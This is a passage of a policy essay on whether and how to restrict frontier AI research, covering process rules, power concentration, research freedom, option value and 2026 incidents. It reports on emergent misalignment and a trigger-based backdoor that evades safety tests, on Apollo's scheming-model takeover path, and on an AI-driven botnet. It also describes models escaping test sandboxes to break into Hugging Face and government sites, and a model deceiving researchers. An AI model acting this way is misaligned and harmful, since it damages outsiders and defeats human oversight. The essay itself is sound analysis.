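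Casper and colleagues' more useful contribution is to distinguish two types of rule. A **substantive** rule limits what developers may do with AI, much like a ban on a food ingredient. A **process** rule governs how they go about it, much like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they conclude that the less people know, the more they need process rules that produce information.

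They list 15 goals for such rules. Developers would register frontier models with the government, whether or not they planned to release them. They would also document their security and computing resources, report serious incidents, and commission outside risk assessments. The hypothetical company with the unreleased model could still run its experiment, but a regulator would know the model existed. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals, and the United States and Britain one each.

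Requiring companies to document risks would also change what they write down. Lawyers often advise engineers against recording a danger in an email, since an opposing lawyer could later show it to a jury. A company required to assess and document its risks can't follow that advice as easily.

Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding ones. This is less reassuring for a smaller developer that made no such commitment. The second is that the information might lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

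A process rule can still be burdensome. If a company needed an outside assessment before each training run and there were only a few qualified assessors, the queue could stop an experiment as effectively as a ban. But the reply does answer a general demand to wait for evidence. The most important missing evidence is about what unreleased models can do, and the companies already have much of it, so a regulator will not get it by waiting. This does not justify banning any particular experiment, and the demand for evidence keeps much of its force against such a ban.

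### Concentration of power

LeCun's main political fear is that a few companies will control what people know. He expects AI assistants to supply most of the information people consume, and told the parliamentary group that society cannot let a handful of American or Chinese companies own them. He thinks rules on research would make this worse because large firms can comply more easily. If compliance cost $2 million a year, for example, it would take 0.002% of revenue from a company with $100 billion in sales and 20% from a start-up with $10 million.

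Howard was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), in which researchers from AI companies, universities and policy groups proposed safety standards for frontier models and discussed licensing their development. He points out that people with the full version of a model can do far more than customers who use it through a restricted service, and argues that licensing would confine the full versions to a few approved companies. If AI became powerful enough to justify such a law, he argues, those companies could become more powerful than any state, and the law might be impossible to undo.

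Howard argues that the rules would do the most harm if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is the situation their supporters had in mind, because they would give a small group control of it. If AI progress stalls instead, the rules will have been unnecessary, but society can live with the damage. He also doubts that governments could enforce them, since people can easily copy a model's weights and could pool their home computers to train one. Thorough enforcement would require surveillance of personal computers.

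One weakness is that AI was concentrating in a few companies without any such law. Howard himself put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at around $100 million, and he listed other advantages of size, such as more data and the ability to use AI to build better AI. A rule that applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation would exempt most small laboratories. Unregulated research done in secret also creates the imbalance that Howard fears, because a company's staff can use a powerful model that outsiders don't know about. Requiring companies to tell the government about such models would reduce the imbalance a little.

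Howard's side can answer that a threshold catches challengers just as they become serious competition. An official who can refuse a licence has real power over who competes, and established companies have a strong incentive to lobby that official. This reply is strong against licensing but much weaker against registration, where a misplaced threshold creates some unnecessary paperwork, as Casper and colleagues note.

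The argument has become personal. In November 2026 LeCun accused Dario Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", according to Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026). He traced the habit back to GPT-2, a language model that in 2019 OpenAI at first released only in reduced form, when Amodei was the company's vice-president of research. *Turing Award Winner's Sharp Words for Anthropic's Chief* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and a version half its size scored 6.72. This suggests that holding back the largest version achieved little once the smaller one was out, though it does not show that either was harmless.

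Amodei had already denied that Anthropic ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp*. He does want mandatory safety testing, export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*. The leading companies have since gone further by calling for limits on superintelligent AI, as Euronews reported on December 1 in *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026).

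A company might support limits because it fears the technology, because limits would hold back its rivals, or both. Outsiders can't easily tell which, so they can better judge whether a proposed rule would entrench the largest firms by reading it to see who would pay for it and who could refuse permission to whom.

### Freedom of science as a right

Article 13 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that "scientific research shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom shall be respected. The EU's lawmakers drew on this idea in the AI Act, whose preamble mentions respect for freedom of science when explaining the Act's research exemption. The legal argument is that scientific research is a protected freedom and much AI research is scientific research, so the burden is on the government to justify restricting it.

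Article 52 of the Charter also allows a law to limit a right if the law leaves the essence of the right intact, is proportionate, and is necessary for a genuine public interest or to protect the rights of others. Article 3 prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, so the Charter's drafters clearly did not think scientists should be free to do anything at all. The Charter binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law.

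A German case shows how a court may treat research whose dangers are uncertain. Germany's constitution strongly protects research and has no express clause that lets parliament limit it. The state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged a national law that required a public register of sites planted with genetically modified crops and imposed strict liability for some damage to neighbouring farms. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law, including its effects on research. The court held that parliament had a special duty of care because scientists had not settled the long-term consequences of genetic engineering.

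It is also debatable how much protection a company deserves when it trains a secret model for profit. Academic freedom exists largely so that scholars can pursue and publish ideas that the powerful dislike, and an employee who may not publish already has little of that freedom. A company can answer that Article 13 protects "scientific research" regardless of who pays for it. It could also invoke the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16, but the EU's Court of Justice has given lawmakers wide room to restrict that freedom.

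The right is therefore best understood as requiring that restrictions on research be justified and proportionate. A ban on training any model above a certain size would be much harder to defend than a duty to report accidents. The right also protects asking questions and publishing the answers more strongly than it protects any particular experiment. Medical researchers, for example, have the same freedom but still need their volunteers' consent.

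### Dangerous experiments for the sake of safety

Safety researchers sometimes have to create the behaviour they are worried about. Developers cannot reliably prevent a failure that nobody understands, and researchers discover some failures only by provoking them. A rule against making models behave dangerously could therefore leave the public less safe.

Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) provided one of the best examples in *Emergent Misalignment*. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

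Training the model on one narrow bad habit also made it misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some answers, the retrained model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a bored user. On a larger set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

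The team also trained comparison models to find out why. A model trained on secure code showed no such change, and a model trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, showed practically none. The flawed code alone was evidently not enough, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers to the main questions about half the time with the marker and almost never without it, so the model would have passed a safety test that left the marker out.

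The team found the effect by accident. A review board that had asked beforehand for a list of expected hazards would probably have received a short and reassuring one. This supports letting researchers follow up odd results without asking permission each time. Developers also have reason to want the finding, since they routinely retrain models on narrow tasks.

But this experiment is weak support for freeing all research. The retrained models answered questions in text and had no tools to act on their answers, so the experiment needed only modest containment. Some such work also doesn't need a frontier model. The effect was weaker in the smaller open-weight models the team tried, but Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

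OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on a much broader version of the argument. Howard recounts that their leaders said they build the most advanced models partly because nobody can properly study the risks without access to them. This is partly true, since a weak model may not show the failures of a strong one. But without limits, the argument would justify almost any training run, including one that created the danger it was meant to study.

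An exemption for "safety research" would also be easy to claim. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and others, which found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability, so a team could improve its scores by doing capability research. A better basis for the exemption would be containment, meaning what the model can reach, who can copy its weights, and whether staff can shut it down if it behaves worse than expected. The emergent misalignment experiments would pass easily, and a company could not qualify just by describing its purpose as safety.

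Some safety researchers would find even this too narrow. To learn how agents misbehave, researchers may need to give them real tools and realistic surroundings, because a model in a sealed environment may recognise the test and behave well. These experiments could be among the most informative, but even well-intentioned experiments can harm outsiders if the containment fails, as it did during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

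## The case that some research cannot be undone

The main argument for restricting AI research is that some errors would cause harm that people could not undo, or could undo only with great difficulty. A research result can lead to lasting harm in four main ways, which differ considerably in how much people can repair afterwards.

### A method becomes known

Once people have learned how to do something, nobody can make them forget it. Sometimes knowing that it can be done is enough for others to work out how. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. The company kept the details of the training private, but the release showed everyone that a method existed. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and explained how it had trained it.

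Anthropic worries about this. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding the evidence protects a commercial lead and keeps faster methods away from careless developers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking METR's conclusions.

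Nobody can withdraw knowledge once it is published, but doing harm with it usually requires other resources. A method for training frontier models is of little use without thousands of specialised chips, and governments can restrict the sale of chips. Defenders also learn from publication. The discovery that training a model in one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general might help a saboteur, but it probably helps more developers avoid causing the problem by accident. The case for secrecy is strongest when a method is cheap to use and hard to defend against, but researchers may not know whether a result fits that description until they have it.

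### Weights get out

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, says open-weight models "come with no undo button". The developer can take down the official download but cannot recall copies people already have. Anyone with a copy can cheaply retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Licences offer little protection. People allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it, and standard tests often miss the change.

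If a developer keeps a model's weights on its own machines, it can add a filter or cut off access on the day it discovers a problem. It can also choose to publish the weights later, a decision it could not reverse.

Theft is just as permanent and in some ways worse, because the developer might not know about it and defenders get no copy to study.

Still, irreversibility alone is no reason to refuse permission, since publishing a poem is also irreversible. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by mid-2025, but warn against treating that as proof of safety. They also cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If somebody else will publish an equally capable model within a year, keeping one set of weights private delays public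 access to that capability by a year at most.

Waiting a year to publish a model's weights can give defenders time to repair software flaws. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a statement from June 2026, reports that one of the company's models found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of a defensive project. People then struggled to repair them as quickly. Had the company published the weights on the first day, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while defenders were still repairing them.

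### A model acts on outside systems

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the early internet, apparently intending it to spread quietly. The program checked each computer for an existing copy, but because an administrator could fake that result, it installed itself one time in seven even when the check found a copy. Morris had badly underestimated how often these checks would happen. Duplicates built up until perhaps 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, stopped working. Administrators removed the program within days.

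They could do so partly because the program never changed its tactics, so a fix for one machine worked on others. In his newsletter *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a prototype that would be harder to stop. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere built a virus that uses open-weight AI models to break into computers. It then runs the models on the victims' chips to work out how to infect more machines. A company can normally stop a misbehaving agent by shutting off the model behind it, but not if the model is running on thousands of hijacked computers.

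The July 2026 break-in did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a more capable group of agents, misaligned to a similar degree, could have been catastrophic. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of one company, and nobody has measured the risk.

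How much people can repair depends on what the agents reach. A firm can restore its servers from backups and change its passwords, but it can't make stolen medical records private again. Engineers could probably clear a very large botnet eventually, at enormous cost. Containment helps more with this route than with the other three, because an agent that never reaches outside systems leaves no damage there to repair.

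### AI builds AI faster than people can check it

Harm could build up through steps that each look reversible. A company can delete a faulty model, but if that model has already written code, selected training data and run safety tests for its successor, the fault may persist in the successor.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, set out two dangers of using highly advanced models inside the company that made them. The first is loss of control to a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend:

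1. The company uses the model to automate AI research, and perhaps safety research as well, without knowing that it is scheming.
2. The work gives the model access to computing power and other resources.
3. The model uses them for its own goals, and nobody detects it.

The other danger could arise even if AI models behave as intended. If AI greatly speeds up a company's research, the company could gain enormous economic and political power before anyone outside knew about it. Stix and colleagues warn that this could disrupt democratic institutions. They expect competition to increase the danger, because the leading company's research speeds up most and that company has a reason to stop releasing its best models.

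Apollo's recommendations include testing for scheming before internal use, limits on which staff can use a model and for what, a board to oversee internal deployment, and emergency plans drawn up with governments. In its report, Apollo argued mainly from incentives and acknowledged that outsiders knew little about what companies did with their internal systems. Some of that information has since become public.

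METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The main index METR used put the figure at 1.9, but including every developer's models lowered it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. At double speed, models advance as far during a three-month safety review as they used to in six months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives more detail.

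Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), also notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check this finding themselves.

METR published a second set of measurements on November 20, this time of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons had doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and the update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff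 judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This unevenness is worrying because, if models improve faster at producing research than at judging it, a company will have more and more work to check and little extra help checking it.

Human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic introduced an automated reviewer, also Claude, and calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

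AI may speed up safety research as well. Anthropic had its AI agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

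Some critics think the whole trend looks steeper than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those seen in practice at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. This is good evidence that real research is messier than a benchmark, and it gives reason to doubt that full automation is close. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

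It is also unclear whether the acceleration would sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which leads to more research and then to better models. A shortage of chips could break this loop, since even a million AI researchers would get little done without computers to run experiments on. The doubling of speed persuaded Davidson that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought, but he still considers a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable".

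On this route, companies could cause lasting harm even without a runaway, just by building on work they have not properly checked. In principle a company could go back to an older model and have people redo everything done since. That gets harder with each generation of models, because fewer people understand the code. One Anthropic employee reported not having personally written any code for about five months.

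### What Anthropic asked for

Fortune reported the June statement in Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), with a headline that described the company as urging "a global pause on development". Anthropic had asked only that the world have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and it promised to help build the systems that a credible pause would need. Quartz (2026) more accurately described the statement as a call for a coordinated mechanism.

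Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It thought a pause by one company would mostly change which company led. Verification would be hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Anthropic's statement says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it leaves all three open. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* also describes the statement as short on specifics.

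Amodei has since become less supportive of pausing. In September he wrote that "pacing" the frontier did not mean halting model training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company can consistently want an option it hopes never to use, but other developers may wonder whether Anthropic would join a pause that its chief executive considers undesirable.

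The company does not treat the danger as remote. In May, Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### The value of waiting

In 1974, economists showed that an irreversible choice has a hidden drawback beyond any damage it does, because it takes away the chance to act on what people learn later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for the development of wild land, and Claude Henry for investment. The benefit of keeping that chance is called option value, and it exists even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

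Suppose the hypothetical company can either run a risky experiment now or study the danger for a year and then decide. Running the experiment now brings a gain of 10 in the first year. After that, there is a 90% chance of a further gain of 50 and a 10% chance of a permanent loss of 200. If the company waits, it gives up the first-year gain.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
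| Run it now | 10 + 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 | 35 |
| Wait, and the study reveals any danger | 0.9 × 50 | 45 |
| Wait, and the study teaches nothing | 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 | 25 |
| Run it now, if the company could repair the loss for 40 | 10 + 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 40 | 51 |

Running the experiment immediately looks attractive on average, but waiting is better if the company will learn whether the danger is real, because it can then cancel a dangerous experiment. If the company would learn nothing from the study, it would face the same gamble a year later and be 10 poorer. If it could repair the loss for 40, it should go ahead at once, since waiting would bring at most 45.

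Waiting for the study is better if it has more than a one in two chance of catching a real danger and never raises a false alarm. METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment, which suggests that a year spent repeating the same tests might not be worth much, though a year spent developing better ones could be.

Amodei makes a similar point about timing. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because there was no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were then too weak to show the failures that mattered. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment work.

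But researchers can learn some things only by running the experiment. In those cases, a smaller version is often useful, with a weaker model or stricter isolation, much as doctors begin a drug trial with a low dose. The company gets some of the information without risking the full 200.

### Objections to waiting

Delaying research means losing lives and knowledge. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In the example, the company gives up 10 by waiting. If it gave up more than 20, running the experiment at once would be better even if the study were certain to reveal any danger.

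About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to six million deaths that AI could have prevented. A 0.075% chance of killing everyone on Earth has the same expected death toll. A one-year delay to all of AI would therefore have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused among people now alive. People who put the risk above 10% will think that reduction easy to achieve, unlike those who think the risk is negligible. Postponing one dangerous experiment should lead to far fewer deaths than delaying all of AI, since hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models.

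Restrictions can remain in force after the reasons for them have gone. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, largely because of the noise, and the ban was still in force when President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. A one-year wait loses much of its value if it is likely to last for decades.

Biologists have done better at revising restrictions. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on containment measures at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Officials relaxed the guidelines over the next few years as the research continued without the feared accidents. It probably helped that a funder's guidelines are easier to revise than a statute. An expiry date could give a law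 some of the same flexibility, because supporters would have to make their case again to renew it.

**Rivals may go ahead.** Suppose the company waits, but a competitor runs the same experiment and any loss falls on everybody. Even if the company later gets its full gain of 50 when all goes well, waiting is now worth 25 (45 minus 20), compared with 35 for going ahead. If both companies waited, each could get 45. Anthropic gives the risk that rivals will go ahead as its reason for insisting on verification.

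This is a serious objection to a company waiting on its own, but any company can use it, since each tends to think itself more careful than the others. Going first can also lead the rival to run its experiment sooner, as OpenAI may have done with DeepSeek by showing that a reasoning model was possible.

**People disagree on the probabilities.** With a fully informative study, waiting is better whenever the expected loss exceeds the gain from starting early, which in the example means a chance of disaster above 5%. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% should run the experiment, and one who puts it at 10% should wait, even if they share the same values. If the possible loss were 10,000 instead of 200, any chance above 0.1% would be enough to justify waiting. For a large enough catastrophe, almost any probability would justify waiting, even one with no evidence behind it.

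### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties deal with uncertain dangers through the precautionary principle. Its milder form lets governments act against a serious threat before scientists are sure of it. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Applied to AI, a strong version would forbid a risky experiment until the company had shown it to be safe.

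The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids everything. Suppose a company wants to test whether AI agents can break into the control systems of a power grid. The test might cause a blackout, but without it engineers might miss a weakness that criminals' agents will later exploit. Both choices carry an uncertain risk of serious harm, so the principle rules out both. People usually avoid this contradiction by noticing only one of the risks, often that of the new technology.

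Defenders have tried to narrow the principle. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Frontier AI arguably meets the first condition. The second is much more doubtful, because someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases within ten years, as Amodei does, cares a great deal about the gains.

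The milder form of the precautionary principle avoids Sunstein's criticism because it lets governments weigh the risks of acting too. But it gives them little help in deciding what to do. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the principle doesn't tell governments what to regulate, and that strict rules could drive AI development to countries with less oversight.

Winter and Bullock would instead have governments prepare to regulate, by requiring companies to report information about frontier systems, protecting whistleblowers and building the capacity to test models. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. They want this work to start early, because institutions take years to build and the chance to act may have passed by the time the danger is obvious. The same problem limits their proposal, because if a model could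 do permanent damage within months of its first warning signs, even a well-prepared government would have to be willing to stop the experiment before it was sure of the danger.

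## Harm caused during AI research in 2026, and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating models in an isolated test environment when they left it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, without being told to. Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their research. These pauses are some of the best available evidence on whether developers will stop dangerous work when no regulator makes them.

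### Risk before release

The model mainly responsible was a research prototype. OpenAI (2026) wrote in an update to its first public account that it had never intended to release the model and had since deactivated it. A rule that takes effect when a model is sold would not have covered this prototype, just as it would not have covered the hypothetical company's model.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers could already use, also took part. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both models to measure their full capabilities. It later found that running a model in the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during the same kind of test. A safety check on the finished product would therefore have missed most of the danger the model posed in the laboratory.

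The people harmed had no part in the research. The models took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, copied some private test material into a public dataset, and used accounts on four other services. Unlike the men who volunteered for the 2006 antibody trial, Hugging Face and its users had not consented, and they had to rely on OpenAI's containment and their own defences.

An OpenAI team saw signs of unauthorised activity in late May. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI's security staff repaired some weaknesses and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests, but the people leading that response did not know what the earlier signs meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, contained it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, almost eight weeks after the first signs, and the company disclosed its involvement on July 21. A target with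 a weaker security team might have taken much longer to notice an intrusion.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used this mainly on the work it considered riskiest, such as its largest training runs, and had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which it improved after the incident, would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that OpenAI had roughly the right tool and misjudged which research needed it. A law that lets developers decide which of their experiments are dangerous would depend on the same kind of judgment.

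### What the companies stopped

OpenAI immediately halted research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each one to decide whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes these measures and says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns.

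The break-in was only one reason for the slowdown. On August 7, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the July incident. Forlini reports that the company's safety framework committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Some slowdown might therefore have happened even without the break-in.

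OpenAI said the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored (running models, as opposed to training them). The monitoring took a smaller share of the company's whole computing budget because it does not cover everything. OpenAI also described "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

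On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because someone had mistakenly left an outside tester's environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, disclosed that the company had paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models).

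| What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | August 28 |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | By August 31 |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Mostly by August 31, though some stayed paused |
| OpenAI's training, testing and tool use with its latest models (second pause, announced September 25) | By October 23, without internet access |

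Anthropic's late announcement mattered because a pause can't reassure a company that fears losing its lead if that company hasn't heard about it. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. This doesn't strictly contradict the later disclosure, since Anthropic had paused particular training tasks and not whole models. But a rival deciding that week whether to slow down would have had little sign that Anthropic had done so too.

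### September

OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites that summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The agents do not appear to have disclosed any private information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

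OpenAI's incident report gave a more recent reason. On September 20, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been closed to the internet. The company's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. In the summer, this had taken eight weeks. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the "kill switch" meant to stop the agent had failed.

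OpenAI judged the escape less serious than the earlier incidents but decided not to restart the training run involved. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running normally. On October 23, the company announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models with their internet access blocked (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company set its strongest models to attack its own containment during the pause. After the July break-in, it had closed many routes to the internet but left some open for services such as logging and identity checks. The attacking agents found flaws in almost all of these services, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 after deciding that its new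 security requirements were in place, but the requirements were evidently not strict enough.

On September 28, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

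OpenAI made a real sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship release, while preparing to sell shares to the public. But it had already trained and tested the model by then. The decision protected customers, while the July incident had harmed people who were not customers, at an earlier stage.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

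SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), shows that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

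The signatories included Anthropic co-founders Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces OpenAI's statement of support, which placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future".

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the letter. That seems doubtful for OpenAI, at least, because it halted some research jobs immediately after the break-in. Two days after the letter appeared, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the incident forced the company to pause training. The letter may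 have made it easier for both companies to describe their pauses publicly as responsible "pacing".

Anthropic uses that word in two senses. One is a company's own decision to put safety ahead of speed, which describes everything that OpenAI and Anthropic did that summer. The other is coordination across the industry, which Anthropic thinks should be verifiable and involve governments. The letter was a request for help with coordination, and it has had little effect so far. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter on September 4 in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing. Later that month President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

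### Did self-restraint work?

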